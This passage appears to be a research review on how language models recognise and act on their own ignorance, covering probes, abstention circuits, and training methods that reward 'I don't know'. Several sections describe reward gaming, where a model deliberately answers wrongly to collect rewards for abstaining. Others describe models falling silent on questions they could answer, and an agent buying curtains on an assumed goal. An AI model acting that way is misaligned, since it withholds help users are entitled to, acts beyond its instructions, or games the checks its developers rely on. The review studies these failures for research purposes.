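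*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) also shows how steering can make a model look better at recognising its ignorance. When the researchers turned up 20 features linked to uncertainty, the model switched to "I don't know" in 30 of 82 cases where it had wrongly given an answer. But they tested only cases where the model had already made a mistake, so the same change might also make it decline many questions it would otherwise answer correctly.

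#### Telling models how sure to be

The fourth phase tested control more directly by telling models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. The prompt no longer suggested that the right option might be missing. As the threshold rose, the models abstained more often, and token confidence from the first phase still helped predict which questions they declined. The link between confidence and abstention therefore doesn't depend on that misleading suggestion.

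The models did not follow the instruction exactly. A model that is 80% confident should be equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold is 80%. At that confidence, DeepSeek was equally likely to do either at a threshold of 76%, Qwen at 67%, Gemma at 54% and GPT-4o at 46%. All four were therefore too cautious, GPT-4o the most. However, the prompt described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for help, and when asking carries no penalty, it makes sense to ask more often than the threshold implies.

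The prompt's wording also strongly affected how often models abstained. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase, so the researchers left it out of their analysis. The results therefore show that confidence can influence abstention in models that can be prompted to abstain, but not that every model uses its confidence this way.

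### Why models answer unanswerable questions

A model can also answer a question despite having internal signs that it is unanswerable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of the network responsible for this. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights on three sets of questions. Some had no definite answer, some asked for a fact missing from the accompanying passage, and some required several documents, one of which the researchers had removed.

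The researchers measured whether each model leaned towards answering or abstaining just before it produced its first token. The model gives every possible token a score, which it converts into a probability. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that could start an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that could start an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive margin means the model leaned towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

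The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, and it separated them from answerable ones with an average area of 0.81. But it still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. That share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The models also made the opposite mistake, declining 32% of the answerable held-out questions.

To find the components behind these decisions, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one a dial that could reduce its effect. The components were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the blocks that process each token separately. They set the dials to maximise the difference in margin between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the dials up, or all of them down, and looked for dials that did not move with the rest. In a typical model, about 5% of components had such dials.

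The components that favoured answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining in later ones. Even when a model eventually abstained, its preference for answering grew through about the first 80% of the layers and then fell sharply. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because the later components correct the early preference too weakly. This could be a failure of control comparable to that of some stroke patients, who judge their memory accurately but don't act on the judgement.

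Making the late components stronger would not solve the problem. When the researchers amplified them about threefold, the share of unanswerable questions the model answered fell from 30% to 20%, but the share of answerable questions it declined rose from 32% to 42%. Amplifying the early components had the opposite effect. In both cases, the total number of mistakes barely changed, so amplification mostly moved the threshold between answering and abstaining.

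The labels "answering" and "abstaining" also simplify what the components do. Removing the components that favoured answering made models answer more often, not less. It also lowered the area under the curve by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen components. The answering components apparently help to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones as well as pushing towards an answer. Removing the components that favoured abstaining lowered the area by only 0.03, so they seem to affect the general level of caution more than the ability to tell the questions apart.

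The network contained information that could have improved its decisions. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate program to decide, from the contributions of the selected components, whether the model should answer. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own preference. Most of the gain came from reducing needless abstentions from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. Mistaken answers to unanswerable questions fell less, from about 30% to 24%.

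The program had the advantage of training on labelled examples, but it also improved on the models' decisions by an average of 7 percentage points on two sets of questions it had not trained on. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found a similar gap in models that answer questions about images. Their activations clearly separated answerable from unanswerable questions even when the models failed to abstain. These gaps suggest that developers could train models to use the signals in their activations.

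These findings all concern faults in the question or the documents supplied with it. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions.

### Separate signals for wrong answers and unanswerable questions

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compared the signals behind these two kinds of failure in five models with 2 to 14 billion weights. Wagner sorted questions into those a model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those nobody could answer, then tested whether token confidence and activations could distinguish the groups. A second test used real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false premise.

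The table shows the area under the curve, with the range across models. The last two rows are comparisons that don't need access to a model's activations.

| Source of the signal | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable | Sound or false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Activations | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Asking the model if it can answer | – | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
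| Words in the question alone | – | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Token confidence helped identify wrong answers but was a poor indicator of whether a question was answerable. On the Reddit questions, it was about as high when the premise was false as when it was sound. A confidence threshold that filters out many wrong answers may therefore miss most questions with false premises.

The activations carried a separate signal for answerability. A probe trained to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions gave similar scores to questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, but much lower scores to unanswerable ones. This could have resulted from the training, since the questions the model got right and wrong were all labelled "answerable". Wagner therefore trained another probe without the questions the model got wrong. It still scored those questions much more like the ones the model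 got right than like the unanswerable ones.

The near-perfect areas under the curve for activations are much weaker evidence than they appear, because a simple program that saw only the words of the question reached 0.87. The unanswerable questions in the first test were often philosophical, so the program could recognise them by their vocabulary. The Reddit questions came from a single source, and their words were much less informative. On those questions, the signal in the activations was weaker than in the first test but still better than the words alone, which is more convincing evidence that the models represent something about the premise itself.

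Asking models to look for false premises did not close the gap. When Wagner told a model to check the premise before answering, it challenged sound premises about as readily as false ones. The instruction changed how readily the model objected but did not help it choose when to object. Applying the instruction only when a probe indicated a problem tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

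Separate thresholds for the two kinds of failure can also preserve more correct answers. In the first test, Wagner limited how often Llama-3.1-8B could answer wrongly or answer an unanswerable question. With one threshold for answerability and another for correctness, the model could give 75% of its correct answers within both limits, compared with 31% using a single threshold on token confidence. The advantage would probably be smaller for the Reddit questions, where false premises are harder to detect.

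Errors and uncertainty may also be linked to different features inside a model. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted two models' multiple-choice answers into four groups, based on whether the model was confident or uncertain and whether it was right or wrong. By comparing the groups, they could look for features linked to uncertainty when the answer was right, and features linked to errors when the model was confident.

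The two sets of features overlapped only partly. Switching off a single feature linked only to uncertainty lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, while switching off those linked only to errors usually had almost no effect. The error features may contain information that an observer could use but the model does not. However, many may have been linked to errors by chance or because of how the researchers defined the groups. When they used a less strict definition of confidence, only 7.5% of the error features in Llama stayed in the same category.

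Features linked to both uncertainty and errors were more useful. Just three of them predicted whether Llama's answers were right with an area under the curve of about 0.79. Patel and colleagues kept only the answers that these features marked as more reliable, which raised Llama's accuracy from 62% to 81% with 53% of the questions still answered. In Kumaran's experiment, GPT-4o gained only five percentage points while declining more questions. However, the two studies used different tests, and the comparison favours Llama because outside software selected its answers, whereas GPT-4o had to decide for itself which questions to answer.

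Developers may not need access to activations to detect wrong answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) found that activations added little information about correctness once researchers had sampled several answers and compared their meanings. Brzezinka likewise found that agreement between five sampled answers predicted whether a description of a famous athlete was right better than the spread of activity across the network did. Sampling five answers takes five times as much computation as generating one, and it can miss an error that the model repeats every time.

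## Experiments that train models to abstain

Many models contain information about their likely errors that they don't use when deciding whether to answer. Training might teach them to use it, but it can also make a model abstain more often without choosing any better which questions to decline. The model then loses right answers along with wrong ones. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to count the right answers a model gives up and test it on subjects it was not trained on.

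### Teaching by example

The most direct method is to train a model on examples of when to admit ignorance. *R-Tuning* (2023) applied it to three early open models with 3 to 13 billion weights. The model first answers a set of training questions, and its answers are checked against the correct ones. In the main version, it then trains on the correct answers together with a statement of whether it is sure. In a variant, it trains to refuse the questions it got wrong. Models trained with the variant refused unanswerable questions at extremely high rates.

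Park and colleagues later applied R-Tuning to a newer model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. The model's average precision, the measure *R-Tuning* uses, rose from 15% to 93%. But when they asked it in a separate conversation whether it knew each answer, its type-2 d′ was −0.24, down from 0.44 before training, meaning it was now more likely to claim to know an answer it got wrong than one it got right. Its accuracy also fell from 43% to 21%.

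The model's claims about its knowledge still matched its results more often than before, 78% of the time, up from 60%. But always replying "no" would have matched them 79% of the time. The test puts R-Tuning at a slight disadvantage because the method teaches a model to express doubt within its answer, not in reply to a separate question. The model may also have lost some right answers by declining the questions.

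A long answer can contain both true and false statements, so a model that refuses the whole question withholds the true ones too. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) train models to leave out only the unreliable parts. They split a model's responses into single statements or reasoning steps and check each one against reference information. They then delete the wrong ones or replace them with "Unsure from Here", and train the model on the edited responses. An adjustable threshold sets how cautious the editing is.

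At the most cautious setting, the share of correct statements in Llama3-70B's responses rose from 51% to 87% across biographies, mathematics, coding and medicine, but the responses were 53% as complete as those after ordinary training. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, uses a score from 0 to 1 that combines completeness and correctness to compare the method with cutting responses at random.

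If completeness counts only what the model is capable of getting right, HALT scores 0.68 on biographies, compared with 0.26 for random cuts and 0.44 for teaching the model to say "I don't know". The model therefore learned something about which statements to leave out. On medical questions, however, HALT and random cuts both score 0.88. If completeness counts everything a user might want, HALT's advantage over the unedited model shrinks on biographies, where it scores 0.33 against 0.26, and it does slightly worse than the unedited model on coding. Whether HALT is worth using depends on how much the reader minds the omissions.

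### Rewarding "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of ready-made examples. A program scores several of the model's answers to the same question, and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns r points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Answering is the better choice when this exceeds r, which means when

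p > (1 + r)/2.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions using different values of r (*Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, 2026). The table gives the threshold each value implies and the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer.

| r | Implied threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / declined |
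|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At −0.5, neither model ever abstained. This was the right policy because the questions had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right.

When abstaining earned a reward of 0.3, 82% of Qwen's remaining answers were correct. Before training, without the option to abstain, it got 67.5% of the questions right. Training removed 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 20 right ones. Under the reward used in training, Qwen's score rose from 35 points per 100 questions to 50. For a user who gains nothing from an abstention, it would have risen only to 38.

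Granite stopped answering altogether. Jha and colleagues suggest that larger models handle such rewards better, but a simpler explanation is the difference in the two models' accuracy. Granite got 47% of the questions right before training, so it would have scored −6 points per 100 questions by answering everything and 30 by declining everything. Qwen would have scored 35 by answering everything. If training pushes a model towards whichever of these two policies scores higher, Granite will stop answering and Qwen will keep answering. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

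Rewards can only strengthen something a model already does occasionally. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite wrote "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. Training with r = −0.25 raised its accuracy from 50% to 66%, but it never abstained.

To get round this, Jha and colleagues first trained Granite on examples in which a random 30% of the answers had been replaced with "I don't know". Because the replacements were random, they showed the model that it could abstain but gave it no information about when it should. After further training with rewards, the model got 35% of the mathematics problems right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 39%. It gave 31 fewer right answers per 100 problems than the model trained on rewards alone, and only 8 fewer wrong ones, although the two runs used different values of r.

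Choosing the examples by the R-Tuning method produced even worse results. When Granite did answer, it was right only 39% of the time, compared with 50% before any training. Jha and colleagues blame the large number of abstentions in the examples, from which the model did not recover.

### How training can end in silence

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can stop answering questions it knows. Let a be the probability that the model answers a given question. Each training step changes its readiness to answer by an amount proportional to a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when a is 0.01. A model that hardly ever answers gets almost no evidence that answering would be rewarded.

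Developers usually add a penalty that should pull the model back if it drifts too far from the original. But the same factor multiplies the penalty's effect, so that effect weakens along with the reward signal.

A model uses the same weights for every question, so losing points on hard questions makes it less likely to answer in general. It can stop answering easy questions before the rewards for answering them have much effect. If it handled every question separately, it would still learn to answer the easy ones.

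Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions, including enough hard ones that answering everything would lose points. They also tracked 500 easy questions that they had kept out of the training. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. Yet when the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it was declining questions it could still answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

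The standard training algorithm, GRPO, can also undo a developer's choice of penalty. It usually divides the rewards for a question by how widely they vary. Suppose that seven of eight attempts at a question are abstentions and the eighth is a wrong answer. A penalty of 9 points makes the rewards vary nine times as much as a penalty of 1 point, so after the division the two penalties have the same effect. Once a model abstains on most attempts, the 9-point penalty, which is meant to set a threshold of 90%, therefore sets the same 50% threshold as the 1-point penalty.

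Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar pattern in a model that was right on 70% of the grade-school mathematics problems it answered. They trained the model with one reward for a right answer and another for "I don't know". When the reward for a right answer was large enough relative to the reward for abstaining, the model still answered at least 60% of new problems after training. When it was too small, the model answered at most 20%. This drop did not occur in any run where answering had a higher average reward than abstaining at the start of training.

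Such a collapse can happen only if answering every question earns a lower average reward than declining every question, so a training set with enough questions the model can answer should prevent it. The collapse can also be temporary. A version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights stopped answering just as quickly, answered nothing for about 6,000 steps, and then went back to answering most of the easy questions. A developer who stopped training before it recovered would have seen the average reward rising towards zero and might have mistaken this for progress.

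### Training on unanswerable questions

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to recognise questions that lack a necessary detail or contain a contradiction. They first trained it to imitate 4,600 worked examples written by a larger model, then used rewards to train it on mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

On an answerable problem, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned nothing, and "I don't know" lost 1 point. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, plus another 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. A model that is sure a problem has an answer should therefore always guess, however small its chance of being right. The reward encourages a model to spot unanswerable problems, but it also discourages the model from admitting when it doesn't know the answer to an answerable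 one.

The table compares several versions of the model. The first three columns are percentages, and d′ follows from the two rates of declining.

| Version | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4 | 18.8 | 48.8 | −0.4 |
| Before training, with five examples in the prompt | 59.2 | 23.2 | 50.4 | 1.0 |
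| Abstain-R1 | 68.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 | 1.3 |
| Abstain-R1 without the penalty for needless abstention | 82.4 | 36.2 | 46.1 | 1.3 |
| Trained on answerable questions only | 4.4 | 0.5 | 67.5 | 0.9 |

Abstain-R1 became much better at distinguishing answerable and unanswerable questions, rather than just more cautious. But putting five examples in the original model's prompt produced most of the same gain without any training, so that model apparently had much of the ability already and needed to be shown how to respond. Training made more of a difference to the explanations, with Abstain-R1 correctly identifying the problem in 55% of unanswerable questions, compared with 44% for the original model with examples in its prompt.

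The penalty for needless abstention affected only the model's threshold for abstaining. Without the penalty, the model declined more answerable and unanswerable questions, but d′, which measures how well it told the two apart, stayed the same. Abstain-R1 got more answerable questions right than the untrained model, but about ten fewer per 100 than the version trained only on answerable questions, so a comparison with the untrained model understates how many right answers were lost by training it to abstain.

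The improvement was much smaller on Abstain-QA, a set of questions from a different source. The model declined 40% of unanswerable questions, up from 30%, and 17% of answerable ones, up from 15%. This raises d′ from about 0.5 to 0.7. On a third test, SelfAware, the model declined 91% of unanswerable questions, up from 82%, but Liang and colleagues do not report how many answerable questions it declined.

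### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question during training and report its confidence, leaving the decision to withhold an answer until later. It then keeps getting evidence about its answers, so it cannot fall silent. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models this way with the reward

R = C − (q − C)².

Here C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have long used. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

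p² − (q − p)².

The second term is the penalty for misstating confidence, and it is zero only when the stated confidence q equals p, the chance of being right. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.09 on average if it gives its confidence as 30%, but −0.27 if it gives it as 90%. Because p² grows with p, the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence in it. With some other penalties for misstated confidence, the same trick can raise a model's score even when right answers earn a point. Under the logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, a model that is less than about 65% sure of its answer scores better on average by deliberately giving a wrong one with zero confidence.

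Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with several paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, discussed its uncertainty, and stated a confidence. The researchers compared this model with one rewarded only for correct answers.

The table shows accuracy, the area under the curve and the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The figure after each slash is the average over six other tests, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

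| Model and source of confidence | Accuracy (%) | Area under the curve | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0 / 53.9 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, token probabilities | 63.0 / 53.9 | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.36 / 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0 / 53.9 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.24 |
| Correctness plus Brier score, stated confidence | 62.1 / 56.2 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.03 / 0.21 |

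After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even though its token probabilities did. Adding the Brier score to training improved this sensitivity with almost no loss of right answers. Stated confidence became about as informative as the token probabilities on familiar questions and more informative on new ones. Calibration carried over less well to the new tests, where confidence still differed from accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, so a threshold chosen on the training questions could be badly wrong elsewhere.

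The reward improved calibration more than the written discussion of uncertainty did. Asking the ordinary model for the same discussion reduced its calibration error on familiar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without the discussion.

The gains were smaller when the model trained on mathematics problems. The area under the curve was 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on other subjects. A short round of imitation training before the reinforcement learning raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.66, but accuracy on the other subjects dropped from 51% to 44%. Damani and colleagues suggest that the imitation training made the model forget some of what it knew.

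Che and colleagues recommend weighting correctness more heavily than the Brier score in the reward. With equal weights, a model with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.0001 on average, so there is little reward for getting better at very hard questions. They doubled the weight on correctness and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same mixture of easy and hard questions that had previously made it stop answering. The share of easy questions it would answer under a confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The confidence scores came from a formula applied to the model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

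### Asking "Do you know?" separately

Park and colleagues trained small models on the two kinds of question they had used in their tests, a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether the model knows the answer. The reward depends on both replies:

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

The reward gives the model one point for a right answer and one point for correctly judging whether its answer is right. If the answer has probability p of being right, claiming to know it scores 2p on average and claiming not to know it scores 1, so the model maximises its average reward by claiming to know the answer only when p is above 50%.

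A model could easily exploit a reward given only for correctly judging whether it knows the answer. It could deliberately fail every question, say it didn't know any of the answers, and earn the reward every time. When Park and colleagues tried such a reward, the model replied "I don't know" to every trivia question. Under the combined reward, a model that deliberately answers wrongly loses 2 points if it claims to know the answer and gains nothing if it says it doesn't.

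Standard reinforcement learning scores individual responses, which is awkward when the reward depends on two separate conversations, so Park and colleagues used an evolution strategy instead. They made many copies of the model, made small random changes to all the weights in each copy, and scored every copy on both kinds of question. They then updated the model with an average of these changes, counting those from the best-scoring copies more heavily, and repeated the process.

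The table shows how Qwen2.5 3B changed, with their percentages converted into numbers per 1,000 questions.

| | Right, says it knows | Right, says it doesn't | Wrong, says it knows | Wrong, says it doesn't | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83 | 274 | 99 | 544 | 0.29 |
| After training | 361 | 151 | 153 | 335 | 1.02 |

The model's threshold for saying that it knew an answer fell, but the rise in d′ shows that it also became better at telling which answers it knew. If it now answered only when it claimed to know, and lost one point for each error, it would score 208 points, compared with 24 if it answered everything. It would also withhold 151 right answers, about three in ten of those it could give.

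Its accuracy also rose, from 36% to 51%, and higher accuracy alone can raise d′. But this probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because the d′ of the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell by one point. Training the 3B model with GRPO raised its d′ to 0.87 with no gain in accuracy, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the evolution strategy.

Another comparison shows that calibration is a poor guide to sensitivity. Training the 3B model to match its confidence to its accuracy cut its calibration error from 73% to 2%, but raised its sensitivity (d′) only from 0.29 to 0.41.

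#### Controls for simpler explanations

Park and colleagues tested whether the models had learned shortcuts. A model might have learned, for example, that it is good at questions about actors and poor at questions about battles. The 3B model's d′ also rose, without further training, on three other sets of English questions: from 0.27 to 1.17, 0.34 to 0.84 and 0.19 to 0.60. This makes a shortcut specific to the training questions unlikely, though all the sets contained short factual questions of a similar kind.

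The skill also carried over to an ordinary prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, although the model had never trained with such a prompt. Its decisions to answer or decline matched its knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%. But its accuracy was 41%, ten percentage points lower than when it had to answer everything, so it declined many questions it could have answered.

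Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 1.5B a set of invented facts to rule out that models simply recognise familiar names. They then gave it the usual training on real trivia and asked whether it knew the invented facts. Its d′ on these was 0.65, compared with 0.20 without the trivia training. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model draws on its own knowledge.

Their other figures greatly weaken this result. The model answered 51.09% of the questions about invented facts correctly, so if it had always said that it didn't know the answer, it would have been right to say so 48.91% of the time. Its replies about whether it knew the answer were right 48.97% of the time. With a d′ of 0.65, this is possible only if it said "yes" to roughly one question in a thousand. The estimate of d′ therefore depends on a handful of "yes" replies, and if the model had answered only when it said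 it knew, it would have withheld nearly all the facts it had just learned.

The trained model had the opposite bias in other languages. Training in English raised the 1.5B model's d′ from 0.08 to 0.29 in Chinese, from 0.27 to 0.42 in Korean and from 0.49 to 0.63 in Spanish, which were much smaller gains than in English. In Chinese, the published figures imply that the trained model claimed to know about 97% of the answers, although it got only 6% right. Some sensitivity carried over to new material, but the threshold for claiming to know an answer did not. A developer would need to reset the threshold for each language or type of question, which requires a continuous measure of confidence instead of a yes or no.

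### Deciding when to get help

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it themselves or pass it to a stronger system. They created the training labels by having each model attempt every problem five times. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was correct. A multiple-choice science question needed three correct attempts, because a lucky guess is more likely.

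They compared training models to imitate these labels with using reinforcement learning to reward decisions that matched them. Both methods used labels made before training, so a model could not earn rewards by failing on purpose, as it can when the reward depends on its current answers. But these labels become outdated if training changes what the model can do, so the researchers retested every model's abilities after training and judged its decisions against the new results.

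In this second test, models trained to output only the label kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept all of theirs. Imitation did less damage when the examples included reasoning before the decision, but the models still lost about 10% to 17% of their performance on average.

Reinforcement learning also usually produced better decisions than imitation. After training to imitate examples that included a larger model's reasoning, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems itself, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had always chosen to solve. It had learned how often it succeeds, but not which problems it can solve. Reinforcement learning raised the share of right decisions to 87.8%. The advantage was less consistent in science,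 where imitation with reasoning did slightly better for Qwen3-14B.

Yang and colleagues report that the improved decisions carried over to subjects and datasets outside the training. But the training may add little to what a user could get by sampling several answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect and always making the same choice scores badly, Qwen3-4B's decisions in mathematics scored 0.80 after reinforcement learning. Measuring how often five sampled answers agreed, which requires no training, scored 0.78. The trained model's main advantage is that it can decide without first generating five solutions.

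### Leaving abstention to an outside filter

A model may not need to learn to abstain if a separate program can assess its answers well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (2026), using three models of 7 to 8 billion weights and three sets of factual questions. They trained the models only to answer correctly. A filter then estimated confidence in each answer and withheld the answer if the estimate fell below an adjustable threshold. The most successful filter was a probe that read the model's activations.

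To compare methods fairly, they set the filter to answer the same share of questions as each model that had learned to abstain. A method can then reduce errors only by giving more right answers or by choosing better which answers to withhold. The table shows the percentage of answers that were wrong, averaged over the nine combinations of models and question sets. TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. UCPO, a newer method, adjusts its rewards during training.

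| Method that teaches abstention | Questions answered | Wrong with this method | Wrong with filter, original model | Wrong with filter, model trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43 | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 56 | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 41 | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a simple filter added to the original model. TruthRL did better than that filter, but mostly because the training improved its answers. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model had got 84.3% wrong. The equivalent figure was 84.6% for a filter on the original model that measured how much several sampled answers differed in meaning. When the filtered model was also trained for accuracy, TruthRL no longer did better.

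The filter also gives control over how often the system answers, so a hospital and a quiz app could use the same model with different thresholds. Zhang and colleagues instead retrained TruthRL with rewards for abstaining of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which imply thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 74%, 73% and 73% of one set of trivia questions. The share answered changed by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. The models in Jha's experiment reacted much more strongly to similar changes, but they chose from a list that included "I don't know", and the reason for the difference is unclear.

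Training for accuracy raised the share of right answers by 2 to 6 percentage points, but it sometimes made the model's own confidence less informative, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. Fitting a new probe after training largely made up for this.

This kind of filter suits factual questions whose answers are either right or wrong. It can withhold an answer, but unlike Abstain-R1, it can't show the user which detail is missing from the question.

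## Which findings about children carry over to models

Language models sometimes make the same mistakes as young children. Even where they don't, experiments designed for children can be worth copying. Like good experiments with children, tests of models need to compare conditions so that the subject can't pass by answering "I don't know" to everything or by learning which replies please the experimenter.

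In *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) turned twelve classic experiments from developmental psychology into text for LaMDA, an early Google chatbot model. On a scale from 0 to 5, LaMDA averaged 4.3 for social and moral understanding but only 1.3 for working out what causes what. None of the experiments tested whether the model recognised its own ignorance, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

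The precautions researchers took when testing LaMDA are still useful. They gave it zero on any task if it failed the control question, a rule also used in studies of children. In pilot runs LaMDA had cited the original papers, so the researchers changed names, objects and colours. For example, they replaced "Blicket", an invented word from a well-known experiment, with "Zerpda".

### Doubt that shows in actions but not in words

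In Kim and colleagues' experiment, children often declined to tell Max which of two toys was in a box, yet claimed to know when the experimenter asked them directly. A tester can check a model for the same mismatch by recording whether it answers or abstains and separately asking how confident it is.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) made this comparison in eight models. The design comes from experiments in which a rat chooses left or right according to a smell, then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts again. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told about a later decision. It then saw its answer again and either committed to showing it to a user or replaced it with "I don't know".

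The confidence ratings predicted this decision much better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an area under the curve that was 0.16 higher on average. In the four models that did not reason before answering, token probabilities predicted correctness better than ratings in words did, with areas of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65. Doubt that was missing from these models' ratings therefore showed up mainly in their token probabilities, not in their actions. Token probabilities had no such advantage in models that reasoned first.

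Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer. In the models that did not reason first, the part of the confidence ratings that token probabilities did not explain predicted abstention, but it predicted correctness no better than chance. However, a mistaken belief that an answer is right would produce the same pattern. The confidence of Koriat and Goldsmith's students was also a better predictor of which answers they reported than of which were correct, and the natural explanation is that they trusted a faulty estimate of whether they were right.

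Agents sometimes do the opposite of what Kim's children did. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a shopping task in which the instructions read only "xxxx". Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the user's goal was missing, but assumed the user wanted grey curtains because an earlier step had selected grey, and clicked "buy now". In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), models correctly reported that a character had no access to some information, then let the character use it. They did this as often after a correct report as they did overall. That study tested whether models recognise the limits of a character's knowledge rather than their own, but there too the models acted against a limit they had just stated.

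The result from children therefore doesn't reliably predict what models will do, but it is a good reason to measure words and actions separately. Testers could also measure when a model searches for information. Baer and Kidd describe experiments in which three-year-olds, chimpanzees and rhesus monkeys checked inside a tube less often if they had watched someone hide an item there. A tester could attach a small penalty to each web search and see whether a model searches mainly when its unaided answer would be wrong. Yang and colleagues trained models to make a similar choice about when to pass a problem to a stronger system.

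### False certainty from knowing the candidates

In experiments by Rohwer and colleagues, most children under six claimed to know which of two familiar toys was in a box, though they readily admitted ignorance when they had seen no toys. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake when it recognised Andrej Karpathy's name and credited him with a paper he did not write. In both cases a plausible answer came easily without evidence for it, but the children had just seen the possible answers, whereas the model was responding to a familiar name.

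This suggests a check on multiple-choice tests, which always supply the possible answers. Testers could ask a model whether it knows the answer to each question before and after showing it the options. Seeing the options can help the model recognise the right answer, so if it claims to know more answers afterwards, that is a problem only if its accuracy does not rise to match.

#### A partial-ignorance test for a model

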